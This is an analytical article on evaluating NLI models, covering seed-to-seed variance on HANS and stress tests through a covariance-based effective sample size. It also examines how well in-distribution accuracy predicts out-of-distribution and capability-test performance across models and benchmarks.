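normalised deviation = (SD on the set / SD on MNLI) × √(size of the set / size of MNLI)

Here SD is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over its ten seeds. If predictions varied independently, the SD would shrink with the square root of the number of examples, and this ratio would stay near 1 for sets whose individual predictions vary about equally.

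For BERT-base it was 0.95 on the harder subset of SNLI and 1.03 on EQUATE's natural text, but 10.95 on HANS and 13.65 on the numerical stress test. RoBERTa-large had the highest value, 27.38, on the numerical test. Its accuracy there averaged 61.3% with a standard deviation of 5.25 points, compared with 90.0% and 0.17 points on MNLI.

A low value isn't always good news. ESIM's was only 0.82 on HANS, but it scored 49.9%, no better than guessing.

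### Splitting the variance

To find the source of the swings, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of accuracy into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run labels example i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy on N examples is the average of these values:

Acc = (1/N) Σᵢ Cᵢ

The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair, so

Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

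These variances and covariances are over random seeds. If a share pᵢ of runs gets example i right, then Var(Cᵢ) = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0 when all runs agree and at most 0.25. The first term is the variance that would remain if the examples varied independently. The second term is positive when examples tend to be right or wrong together in the same run.

The first term is at most 0.25/N, however unpredictable the individual examples are. With 30,000 examples, it can contribute an SD of at most 0.29 points. BERT-base's SD on HANS was 1.51 points, so nearly all of the variation must come from covariance.

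The table gives both SDs for BERT-base, in percentage points. The last column is a new calculation, explained below.

| Test set | Examples | Total SD | SD from the per-example term | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 5,500 |
| SNLI, harder subset | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1,800 |
| EQUATE, natural text | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1,100 |
| Negation stress test | 9,815 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 670 |
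| Word-overlap stress test | 9,815 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 440 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 130 |
| Numerical stress test | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 60 |

Multiplying the squared per-example SD by N gives the average variance of a single example. This is about 0.03 for both MNLI and HANS, so BERT's answers to individual pairs are about as stable on HANS as on MNLI, but the HANS answers change together. On the numerical test, answers to single examples are also less stable, with an average variance of about 0.08.

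### 30,000 examples that vary like 130

Let v be the average variance of a single example, and ρ the average covariance between two examples divided by v. The variance of accuracy is then

Var(Acc) = (v/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The bracket is the factor by which covariance inflates the variance. Dividing N by it gives the effective number of examples:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the same formula for repeated judgements by one language model. For HANS, the bracket is the ratio of the two variances, (1.51/0.10)² = 228, so BERT's accuracy on the 30,000 examples varies between seeds as much as it would on about 130 (30,000/228) examples that varied independently.

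The average correlation behind this is only ρ ≈ 0.0076, but it applies to 450 million pairs of examples. As N grows, N_eff approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, which is 132 here. A version of HANS with 3,000 examples from the same templates would already have an N_eff of about 127, so the other 27,000 examples barely make the score more stable.

The figure of 130 applies to BERT-base under one training procedure, and it assumes that the 130 imaginary examples would have the same average variance as the real ones. Rounding in the published SDs alone allows anything from about 120 to 145. With only ten seeds, a 95% interval for the total variance would put the figure between about 40 and 280, assuming roughly normal scores. HANS still measures any one finished model's accuracy on these templates very precisely, because it has 30,000 pairs.

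Templates can cause a related problem when the models are fixed. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert rules for *DiagnosticIQ*. Because a model's results on questions from the same rule tend to be correlated, they estimate an effective sample size of about 130. Statistical tests that account for this can't distinguish between the three leading language models.

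### Why template sentences succeed or fail together

The 1,000 pairs from a HANS template have the same grammar and draw on a small shared vocabulary. "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The doctor near the judge danced" pose the same problem with different words. If one run's weights make it slightly better at that problem than another run, the two runs give different answers to many of the 1,000 pairs. Zhou and colleagues plotted how strongly the predictions on any two examples correlated during training. With HANS in template order, the plot showed clear blocks of highly correlated examples. The same plot for MNLI showed weak correlations throughout.

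If examples from different templates were unrelated, an average correlation of only 0.23 within each template would be enough to reduce the effective number of examples from 30,000 to 130. That number would fall to 30 if all the examples in each template always succeeded or failed together and all templates varied equally.

Zhou and colleagues also show the two HANS examples with the highest covariance, 0.278. In one, the model must decide whether "The author encouraged the lawyer" follows from a sentence in which that clause comes after "though". In the other, it must decide whether "The senators supported the manager" follows from a sentence about what a lawyer thought. This covariance is the largest that ten runs can produce (0.25 × 10/9), and it implies that the same five runs got both examples right. It is weaker evidence than the blocks, because some of the 450 million pairs would match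 perfectly by chance.

Naik and colleagues built the numerical stress test from about 2,500 sentences from algebra problems, using three rules. For entailment, they changed a number and put "more than" or "less than" before it, so "350 pounds of cement" might become "less than 750 pounds of cement". For contradiction, they either changed a number or added one of those phrases and left the number the same. For neutral, they swapped the premise and hypothesis of the entailment pair. A small change in how a model treats "more than" and "less than" could therefore affect thousands of answers.

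The other stress tests allow a nearly controlled comparison, because most of them alter the same MNLI sentences. In the word-overlap test, every hypothesis ends with "and true is true", and the total SD is nearly five times the per-example SD. In the spelling test, which alters a different word in each example, the total SD is 0.28 and the per-example SD is 0.22. The sentences are equally varied in both tests, so the shared phrase likely causes most of the covariance in the word-overlap test.

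A test can cover only one ability without swinging. *ConjNLI* (2020) tests inference from sentences with conjunctions, using more varied examples. Over ten RoBERTa runs, its total SD was 0.59 points and its per-example SD was 0.49.

### Choosing checkpoints with the test itself

If MNLI accuracy is a poor guide to the best checkpoint for HANS, part of HANS might be a better one. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of each analysis set to choose a checkpoint of BERT-base and the remaining 20% to score it, and compared this with choosing by MNLI accuracy. The table gives means and SDs over the seeds.

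| Analysis set | Mean, chosen by MNLI | Mean, chosen by the set itself | SD, chosen by MNLI | SD, chosen by the set itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6 | 64.3 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Numerical | 41.1 | 48.2 | 3.49 | 2.64 |
| Word overlap | 59.9 | 66.0 | 0.88 | 2.70 |
| Antonyms | 62.9 | 67.2 | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| SNLI, harder subset | 80.9 | 81.0 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The means rose by up to 7.1 points on the sets with large swings, but the runs didn't become consistently more alike, and the standard deviation on word overlap tripled. Zhou and colleagues conclude that different seeds produce models with different abilities on these sets, and that better selection can't remove the instability.

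The gains may overstate how much selecting a checkpoint this way would help a user. If the split was random, both parts contained pairs from every HANS template, so a checkpoint could score higher by fitting those templates without handling syntax better in general. Zhou and colleagues warn that analysis sets are easy to overfit and advise against using them as benchmarks.

Selection helps much less on ordinary tests. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied 75 fine-tuning runs of generative models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3. The best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points. On mathematics, however, choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on roughly 310 validation examples gained 0.01 points over keeping the last one, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Much of a checkpoint's advantage on one sample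 of questions may be luck. On HANS the advantage does carry over from one part of the test to the other, because the model's answers to the examples in both parts change together.

### Are the swings noise?

An obvious reply to all this is that the swings aren't noise at all, and that HANS has simply found real differences between models that MNLI can't detect. A theorem in Jordan (2023), *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, makes it possible to test this. Jordan separates the variance in a test score that comes from the particular test examples from the variance in accuracy that would remain with unlimited examples of the same kind. An unbiased estimate of the latter is

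[N/(N − 1)] × [Var(Acc) − (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ)]

Apart from the first factor, which is almost exactly 1, this is Zhou and colleagues' covariance term. By this estimate, more than 99% of BERT's variance on HANS and on the numerical test reflects real differences between runs. The share for MNLI accuracy is only about 44%, and the rest is due to chance in the selection of test examples. So the reply is largely right. If these figures hold for other sets of runs, noise in HANS scores can't explain a weak correlation with accuracy across seeds, but noise in MNLI accuracy could reduce a perfect correlation to about 0.66.

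Jordan's own experiments show that such real differences do not always appear. Over 1,000 runs on a small paraphrase dataset, BERT-base's test accuracy had an SD of 0.80 points, but the estimated SD of the real differences between runs was only 0.21. For BERT-large, the two SDs were 2.24 and 2.08. In image classification, real differences were tiny on ordinary test data and much larger on data that differed from the training set, which fits the contrast between MNLI and HANS.

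"Real" has a narrow meaning here, though, because the theorem assumes the examples are independent draws from one distribution. For HANS, that distribution is sentences from the same 30 templates. A claim about syntax in general depends on how the models would do on other templates.

A real difference may also be temporary. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training data fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one, "move the first auxiliary verb". They trained models with 50 seeds for each mix of training data, and every model reached 100% accuracy on in-distribution sentences. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, some runs settled at 100% or 0%, while others kept oscillating between checkpoints. An oscillating run's final score depends heavily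 on when training stops.

BERT's swings probably include both temporary differences between checkpoints and lasting differences between runs. The jumps between neighbouring checkpoints on the numerical test are clearly temporary. On HANS, picking each run's best checkpoint hardly reduced the SD, which suggests that some runs are consistently better than others. This resembles the lasting clusters that Juneja and colleagues found on the Quora task.

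### Reporting the two parts

Zhou and colleagues recommend running several seeds and reporting the per-example variance and the covariance along with the mean and total variance. They interpret the per-example variance as a measure of how stable individual predictions are, and high covariance as a sign that the model processes many examples similarly. In the longer term, they want analysis sets with more varied grammar and vocabulary, and models that learn the relevant structure reliably.

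This is good advice, but the per-example variance should be reported with the mean, because a model that fails every example in every run has zero variance. The covariance should also be reported with its sign. Zhou and colleagues publish its absolute value, but on SNLI it must be negative, because the total SD of 0.11 is below the per-example SD of 0.13.

Training ten seeds can take too much compute for a large model, but fluctuations between the checkpoints of a single run may indicate how much scores vary between seeds. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 language models with a billion parameters each, varying the initial weights or the order of the data. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more over a run's last checkpoints also showed more variation between initialisations (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). Averaging over checkpoints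 also made small models' scores better predictors of large models' scores. These benchmarks tested knowledge, mathematics and code, so a developer would still need a few seeds to confirm that checkpoint fluctuations indicate seed variation on a template test.

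## Comparisons across architectures, sizes and datasets

The hundred BERT runs spanned 1.2 points of MNLI accuracy. Published models span a much wider range. For example, a large RoBERTa scores eight points higher than DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Over a range that wide, accuracy predicts performance on other data much better, at least on average.

### The line in image classification

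The strongest evidence comes from image classifiers. Miller and colleagues trained 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested them on the original test set and a newly collected one. On the probit scale, accuracy on the original set explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on the new one. The figure was 99.6% for 219 models tested on ImageNet, a larger dataset, and a re-collected version of its test set. For 162 models that classify satellite images, it was 98.4% when the new images came from later years. Most models were less accurate on the new data, but their original accuracy predicted the size of the drop.

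Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Changing a model's settings, shortening its training or reducing its training data only moved it along that line.

Two of the exceptions are relevant to behavioural tests. The first is a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, with test images from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model. They suspected that the images from one hospital were too alike, and simulated this by filling a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few pictures. Scores on that set varied much more. HANS has the same weakness because its examples are built from only 30 templates.

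The other exception is random noise added to the test images, which reduced R² to 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. A shift that looks simple to a human can therefore disrupt the linear relationship, and there is no reliable way yet to predict which shifts will.

### GLUE-X: nineteen language models on eight tasks

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison for language, fine-tuning 19 pre-trained models on eight GLUE tasks and testing them on 15 datasets from other sources. The models ranged from ALBERT-base (12 million parameters) to GPT2-large (774 million). Within each task, all the models had the same training data and test items, unlike the seven depression classifiers in DECK.

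Averaged over the tasks, out-of-distribution scores rose almost linearly with in-distribution scores, by about 1.2 points for each extra point. ELECTRA-large, an encoder trained to spot replaced words, came first both in-distribution (89.2) and out-of-distribution (74.6). The smallest GPT-2 came last on both (79.3 and 61.2).

The correlations in the table are newly calculated from the published scores of the 19 models. The third column gives the standard deviation of the in-distribution scores, in points.

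| Task | Out-of-distribution data | Spread | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | MNLI in other genres, two caption-based sets | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| RTE (inference) | Science questions, HANS | 7.7 | 0.95 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | Caption-based sentences | 1.7 | 0.95 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | News | 1.7 | 0.92 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | School grammar exams | 7.6 | 0.88 |
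| SST-2 (sentiment) | Film, business and product reviews | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | News paraphrases (MRPC), Twitter | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| MRPC (news paraphrases) | Quora questions (QQP), Twitter | 2.1 | 0.60 |
| *Average of all eight* | | 2.9 | 0.96 |

The MNLI figure is inflated because one of its three test sets is the "mismatched" half of MNLI itself. The CoLA results show that a large drop in performance doesn't imply a weak correlation. No model scored above 38 on the grammar exams, but the models ranked in much the same order as on the original test.

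Yang and colleagues contradict themselves on the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP. They describe the relation for MRPC as inverse in the main text but call it extremely weak for both tasks in the appendix. However, their scores give moderate positive correlations for both. With 19 models, the 95% Fisher intervals run from 0.20 to 0.83 for MRPC and from 0.38 to 0.88 for QQP. The true uncertainty is greater because many of the models are different sizes of the same architecture.

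Range restriction may well have weakened the correlation for QQP, since all 19 models scored between 88.6 and 90.6. XLNet-large was 0.2 points more accurate than ELECTRA-large in-distribution but 12 points worse out-of-distribution.

On MRPC, the three highest out-of-distribution scores all belong to T5 models, including T5-small, which ranked only fifteenth in-distribution. The original T5 was trained on labelled tasks during pre-training, including the GLUE tasks, so the Quora questions used as new data for MRPC were probably not new to it. Without the three T5 models, the correlation rises to 0.70.

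### Three shapes of relation

GLUE-X compares finished models, whereas Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, followed a few models from near-chance performance upwards. They used three sizes each of T5 and DeBERTa and varied the number of training steps, training examples and adjustable parameters. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training source and three out-of-distribution test sets. They found that the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance took three shapes.

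The most common relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores was a straight line. As models trained to find names in Wikipedia sentences (Few-NERD) improved in-distribution, they also improved steadily on social media posts (WNUT), though by less than a point for each point gained. Results were similar for sentiment and most of the toxicity data, but the sentiment plots contain two lines, a shallow one mainly for T5-small models and a steeper one, starting at about 85% accuracy, for the larger models.

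AdvQA is a question-answering test written to defeat models trained on the SQuAD dataset. Scores on it barely rose until models were fairly good at SQuAD, then climbed quickly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts first and more general skills later.

The third shape, a V, appeared in NLI. As accuracy on MNLI rose, accuracy on ANLI, another dataset written to fool models, first fell and then recovered. The proposed explanation is that moderately capable models become good at a distracting task, such as detecting word overlap, before they learn to ignore it.

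The V for ANLI spans only a narrow range of accuracies, from about 28% to 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Yuan and colleagues also removed outlying points by hand to make the fits clearer, which makes the exact shapes less trustworthy. The curves may still help explain why studies can disagree, since a set of models from the left arm of the V would give a negative correlation and a set from the right arm would give a positive one.

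None of the shapes fits the results on toxic comments that an automated attack had altered with typos and distracting sentences. Accuracy on these comments fell throughout as in-distribution accuracy rose. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also produce such a negative relation.

### An NLI CheckList with 17 capabilities

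Most of these datasets change the source of the text, whereas a behavioural test isolates a capability. In *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*, Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021) built a CheckList for NLI with 194 templates and 184,000 examples. They ran it on publicly available models that others had fine-tuned on MNLI.

Average CheckList scores closely follow MNLI accuracy. DistilBERT scored 82.2% on MNLI and 54.6% on the CheckList, BERT-base 84.5% and 59.4%, RoBERTa-large 90.2% and 68.2%, and DeBERTa-large 91.3% and 69.9%. The correlation over these four models is 0.998, though four points are too few to estimate the strength of the relation precisely.

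The results by capability are less tidy. Accuracies are in per cent, with the number of templates in brackets.

| Capability | DistilBERT | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax (8) | 90 | 96 | 100 |
| Presupposition (17) | 92 | 93 | 99 |
| Causes (6) | 61 | 70 | 93 |
| Word meaning (9) | 85 | 83 | 90 |
| Conditionals (2) | 47 | 52 | 82 |
| Relations (3) | 75 | 71 | 79 |
| Coreference (8) | 61 | 59 | 74 |
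| "And", "or" (27) | 63 | 64 | 70 |
| Comparatives (22) | 49 | 64 | 68 |
| Categories of things (6) | 60 | 49 | 68 |
| World knowledge (5) | 30 | 37 | 68 |
| Negation (7) | 69 | 67 | 67 |
| Quantifiers (12) | 45 | 45 | 67 |
| Time (24) | 41 | 47 | 61 |
| Numbers (12) | 34 | 31 | 53 |
| Space (8) | 40 | 53 | 36 |
| Implicature (19) | 16 | 30 | 35 |

RoBERTa beat BERT on 15 of the 17 capabilities, tied on negation and did much worse on space. BERT, which was only 2.3 points more accurate than DistilBERT on MNLI, beat it on ten capabilities, tied on one and lost on six. Accuracy therefore predicted the winner on almost every capability when the gap was nearly six points, but only somewhat better than chance when it was about two.

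As on HANS, average accuracy can hide the fact that a model always gives the same answer. Tarunesh and colleagues wrote many of their templates in pairs, one with the answer "entailment" and one with "contradiction". The table gives accuracy on the entailment template first, then on the contradiction template.

| What the pair requires | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Matching "he" and "she" to names | 99.5 / 4.7 | 97.7 / 92.6 |
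| Ordering two events | 50.0 / 64.2 | 88.6 / 96.0 |
| Comparing two distances | 99.5 / 0.8 | 88.9 / 49.7 |
| Comparing birth years ("before", "after") | 2.7 / 95.8 | 95.6 / 0.0 |
| Comparing birth years ("earlier", "later") | 93.0 / 0.2 | 99.9 / 0.0 |

RoBERTa could match pronouns to names and put events in order, but BERT mostly couldn't. Neither model compared the numbers in the birth-year questions. Each tended to predict one label, and BERT's label changed with the wording. Averaging over both halves of these questions would put both models near 50% and hide the difference between their biases.

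BERT's answers also depended more on the words in a template than RoBERTa's did. With the premise "A, but not B, is an engineer" and the hypothesis "B is an engineer", BERT got 0% right for male names, but 92% when "professor" replaced "engineer". It scored between 20% and 80% on 58 of the 194 templates, compared with 28 for RoBERTa. Ten participants in the International Linguistics Olympiad were also better at guessing RoBERTa's next answer than BERT's after seeing examples of each model's answers to similar sentences.

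The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RoBERTa's training, because the RoBERTa model was also larger (RoBERTa-large versus BERT-base).

### From 60 million to 13 billion parameters

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, extended the comparison to much larger models. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to nearly 13 billion parameters, using three seeds for each. The models were encoders (RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3), decoders (GPT-2 and OPT) and T5. For data, they collected the pairs of training and test sets that recent robustness papers had used.

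On the Quora questions, every model exceeded 89% accuracy. The models' average scores on a CheckList of 53 tests were much lower and varied far more, falling to 51% for the smallest OPT model. No model reached 95% on even half of the tests, and on seven tests, covering five capabilities, every model scored 60% or less.

Larger models generally did better on the CheckList, but the gains were irregular and levelled off. On several tests, moving up one size within a family lowered the score by ten points. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned two decoders that were new at the time, Llama-2-13B and TüLU-2-13B, and neither outperformed the 11-billion-parameter T5.

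They also collected challenge sets, which are test sets designed to be hard, and recorded the best score among all models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy. Sentiment models passed nearly unharmed, with at least 94.5% on every set. NLI models did worse. The best scores on HANS were 98.9% for lexical overlap, 71.2% for the constituent heuristic and 70.3% for the subsequence heuristic. (The paper also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which can't be right. The three parts are equally large, so no model could exceed the average of the three best scores, 80.1%.)

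That is real progress on lexical overlap, where BERT-base averaged about 62% over its hundred runs. Models improved more slowly on the other two heuristics. A model that gets the entailment half of the constituent pairs right scores 71% overall with only 42% on the non-entailment half. All these models had high in-distribution accuracy, but the best had solved only one of the three problems in HANS.

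The last kind of test was the contrast set, a small group of nearly identical examples with different correct labels. For instance, an expert might change a few words in a favourable film review to make it unfavourable. The model gets credit only if it labels every example in the group correctly, which is hard to do with a shortcut. For this test, Gupta and colleagues prompted Flan-T5-11B, which had already been trained on almost all the tasks involved, instead of fine-tuning their own models. Its accuracy on the original examples was well above the share of groups it labelled entirely correctly.

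Flan-T5-11B was more accurate on almost every task than the older models whose results were published with the original contrast sets in 2020. It was also much more consistent on four tasks, including film reviews, but on others, such as the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, its consistency did not improve to match its accuracy.

### Changes of domain and tests of a capability

These results suggest that accuracy carries over better to a new source of text than to a test of one capability. Gupta and colleagues found 14 pairs of training and test sets on which at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than three points on the new data. They advise against using those pairs to study robustness. The test data came from a challenge set in every pair where out-of-distribution accuracy fell below 44%.

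Yuan and colleagues' sentiment results are similar. A T5-large model trained on Amazon reviews was 90.9% accurate on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on film reviews from IMDb. Its accuracy fell to 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences written to fool models.

A plausible reason for the difference is that film reviews and product reviews call on roughly the same mixture of skills, and the same shortcuts work on both. A model that is better at this mixture will usually classify both kinds of review more accurately. A capability test draws on only one of these skills, and its author has often deliberately removed the shortcuts. Two models can reach the same accuracy with different skills, as BERT and DistilBERT nearly do.

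The boundary isn't clear, though. The same sentiment model scored only 49.9% on tweets, which nobody had designed to be difficult. According to Gupta and colleagues, models trained on MNLI do well on image captions but struggle with dialogue. Low scores can also correlate strongly with test-set accuracy, as the grammar exams in GLUE-X show. Most of the evidence on capability tests concerns how low the scores are. Gupta and colleagues plot accuracy against CheckList performance but don't report a correlation, and the narrow range of accuracies on the Quora questions would weaken one.

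### Does accuracy do the work, or pre-training?

RoBERTa-large has more parameters than BERT-base and was pretrained on more text. Either difference could have raised both its MNLI accuracy and its CheckList score. If so, higher accuracy is a good sign of a better model, but a developer who raises accuracy in some other way shouldn't expect the same improvement in behaviour.

One way to check whether accuracy predicts robustness is to compare models at equal accuracy, as Liu and colleagues did on 14 datasets in NLI, sentiment analysis and question answering. They were testing the popular idea that a model should be more robust if it needs fewer labelled examples to reach a given accuracy, because it has had less opportunity to pick up the quirks of those examples. They tried three ways of reducing the number of examples needed.

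The first was prompting, which turns the task into filling in a missing word, so that fine-tuning resembles pre-training. With few training examples, this made BERT-base quicker to learn and more robust on average. The advantage disappeared at about 1,000 examples for NLI and 130 for sentiment. MNLI has nearly 400,000, so prompting is unlikely to make a difference there.

The second was model size, from a two-layer BERT to the 24-layer BERT-large. Larger models needed fewer examples on every task. They also had greater effective robustness on sentiment, but on NLI and question answering they stayed on the same line as the small models, so a larger BERT did better on new data by about as much as its accuracy implied.

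The third was the amount of pre-training text. Liu and colleagues compared RoBERTa models pre-trained on 10 million, 100 million and a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Among models with equal accuracy on the original test set, those pre-trained on more text had higher average robustness in NLI and sentiment analysis, but not in question answering.

The averages again hid differences between datasets. For example, more pre-training text made no difference to question answering on average, but it helped models trained on SQuAD with biomedical questions. Most of the test sets also involved a change of domain. HANS was included, but the main results don't report it separately, so the study provides little evidence about whether equally accurate models handle syntax equally well.

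Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern. T5 with three billion parameters was only 1.2 points more accurate than T5-large on MNLI but 9.8 points more accurate on ANLI. MNLI accuracy alone would have understated the benefit of the larger model.

The relation between MNLI and ANLI accuracy reversed when prompted models were compared with fine-tuned ones. In the same study, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, given a few examples in its prompt, scored 71.2% on MNLI and 50.9% on ANLI, while the fine-tuned T5-large scored 89.4% and 36.2%. This is partly because text-davinci-003 hadn't been fitted to MNLI's quirks. It may also have seen some of the test data during pre-training, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

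Training data can have the same effect. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI, a set of machine-generated examples modelled on challenging patterns in MNLI. The model's in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%, but it did well on all three parts of HANS, where models trained on older datasets had failed despite higher in-distribution accuracy. Accuracy on WANLI isn't directly comparable with accuracy on MNLI, because WANLI is a harder test. This makes it difficult to choose between training sets by held-out accuracy.

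These comparisons suggest that pre-training and training data are the main causes of differences in behavioural test results. Accuracy tracks these causes well when models differ a lot and share a training set, but badly when the differences are small, as they were among the hundred BERT runs, or when the models learned the task in different ways.

### Newer encoders and decoders

The newest fine-tuned models in these comparisons date from 2023, and encoders have improved since then. The 2026 encoder UltraBERT leads BERT-base on GLUE by slightly more than RoBERTa-large leads BERT-base on MNLI. If the older pattern holds, UltraBERT should do better than BERT-base on most capabilities.

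DeBERTa-large was about a point more accurate than RoBERTa-large on MNLI and scored 1.7 points higher on Tarunesh and colleagues' CheckList, but it remained weak on space, numbers, world knowledge and implicature. Training RoBERTa on several NLI datasets, including ANLI, raised its CheckList score by more, 2.9 points, but left much the same weaknesses. We therefore can't tell from a GLUE average whether UltraBERT has overcome them.

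For decoders, the most recent broad evidence concerns general-purpose models rather than fine-tuned classifiers. Epoch AI's benchmark correlations show that a model good at one thing still tends to be good at others, but some agreement of this kind comes from size alone. Accuracy is therefore probably a weaker guide for choosing between two fine-tuned decoders of the same size than these correlations suggest.

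## Why accuracy can miss a capability

Accuracy is an average over all the test examples, and most of them don't depend on any one capability. Let q be the share of test examples that a model can't reliably get right without the capability in question. Then

accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on the other examples + q × accuracy on the examples that need the capability

BERT's scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66% across its hundred fine-tuning runs. If q is 0.5%, a rise from 0% to 66% on the capability adds only 0.33 points to test-set accuracy, which is barely more than the standard error of the difference between two runs' MNLI accuracies.

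An example that contains a negation doesn't necessarily count towards q for negation. Despite its CheckList failures, BERT did well on the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, presumably because other words made the sentiment clear.

### Counter-examples in MNLI

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that support and contradict each of the three heuristics in HANS. The last two columns are new calculations. The final column is the expected number of contradicting pairs among the 9,815 development pairs, if they are as common there as in the training set.

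| Heuristic | Supporting | Contradicting | Heuristic is right | Expected in development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% | 6.5 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% | 1.4 |

The counts for lexical overlap include those for the other two heuristics, so a model that misclassified every pair that contradicts a heuristic would lose about 0.07 percentage points of accuracy.

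Even these few pairs are weak evidence against the heuristics. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit these 133 by learning to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees that pattern. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 727 non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The definition seems to be the same, and neither paper explains why the counts differ. Still, 727 pairs are only 0.19% of the training set, and the same share of the development set would be about 18 pairs.

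### Cues that crowd workers left behind

The heuristics work so well on MNLI because of how people wrote the examples. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises to infer from, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI and 35.4% on matched MNLI. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on matched MNLI.

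Some of the cues may come from the instructions. SNLI's instructions included the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors." "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest cues for entailment. Workers also tended to negate the premise when writing a contradiction. When writing a neutral hypothesis, they tended to add a reason or purpose, which made these hypotheses longer.

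To write entailed hypotheses, crowd workers often seem to have deleted words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. If the three labels were equally common, "entailment" would be the right answer for about 96% of the pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The lexical overlap heuristic therefore describes fairly accurately how the workers wrote.

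Since the test set contains the same cues, a model that ignores them loses accuracy unless it can solve those examples some other way.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test sets into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. These are the results on matched MNLI for three models that predate BERT, in per cent:

| Model | All | Easy | Hard |
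|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Overall accuracy doesn't show how much worse the models do on the hard examples, but it still ranks the models correctly. The hard examples make up 46% of this test set, so a model can hardly improve on them without improving overall. Examples that need the capabilities HANS tests are hundreds of times rarer, so overall accuracy can miss those capabilities.

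The split is only a rough guide to which examples a model solves by shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues point out that easy examples can involve real inference, such as from "dog" to "animal". They also warn that deleting easy examples can create new cues. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a cue for the other two labels.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on NLI data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, so hypotheses written by different models may share patterns that differ from those in the crowd workers' hypotheses.

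### What a few hundred training examples can do

Tu and colleagues studied why pre-trained models do better on HANS than older models. They fine-tuned each model on MNLI and on the Quora duplicate questions (QQP), using five seeds and up to 20 passes over the data, and kept the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy. For QQP, the harder test was PAWS, 677 question pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table gives mean accuracies in per cent.

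| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
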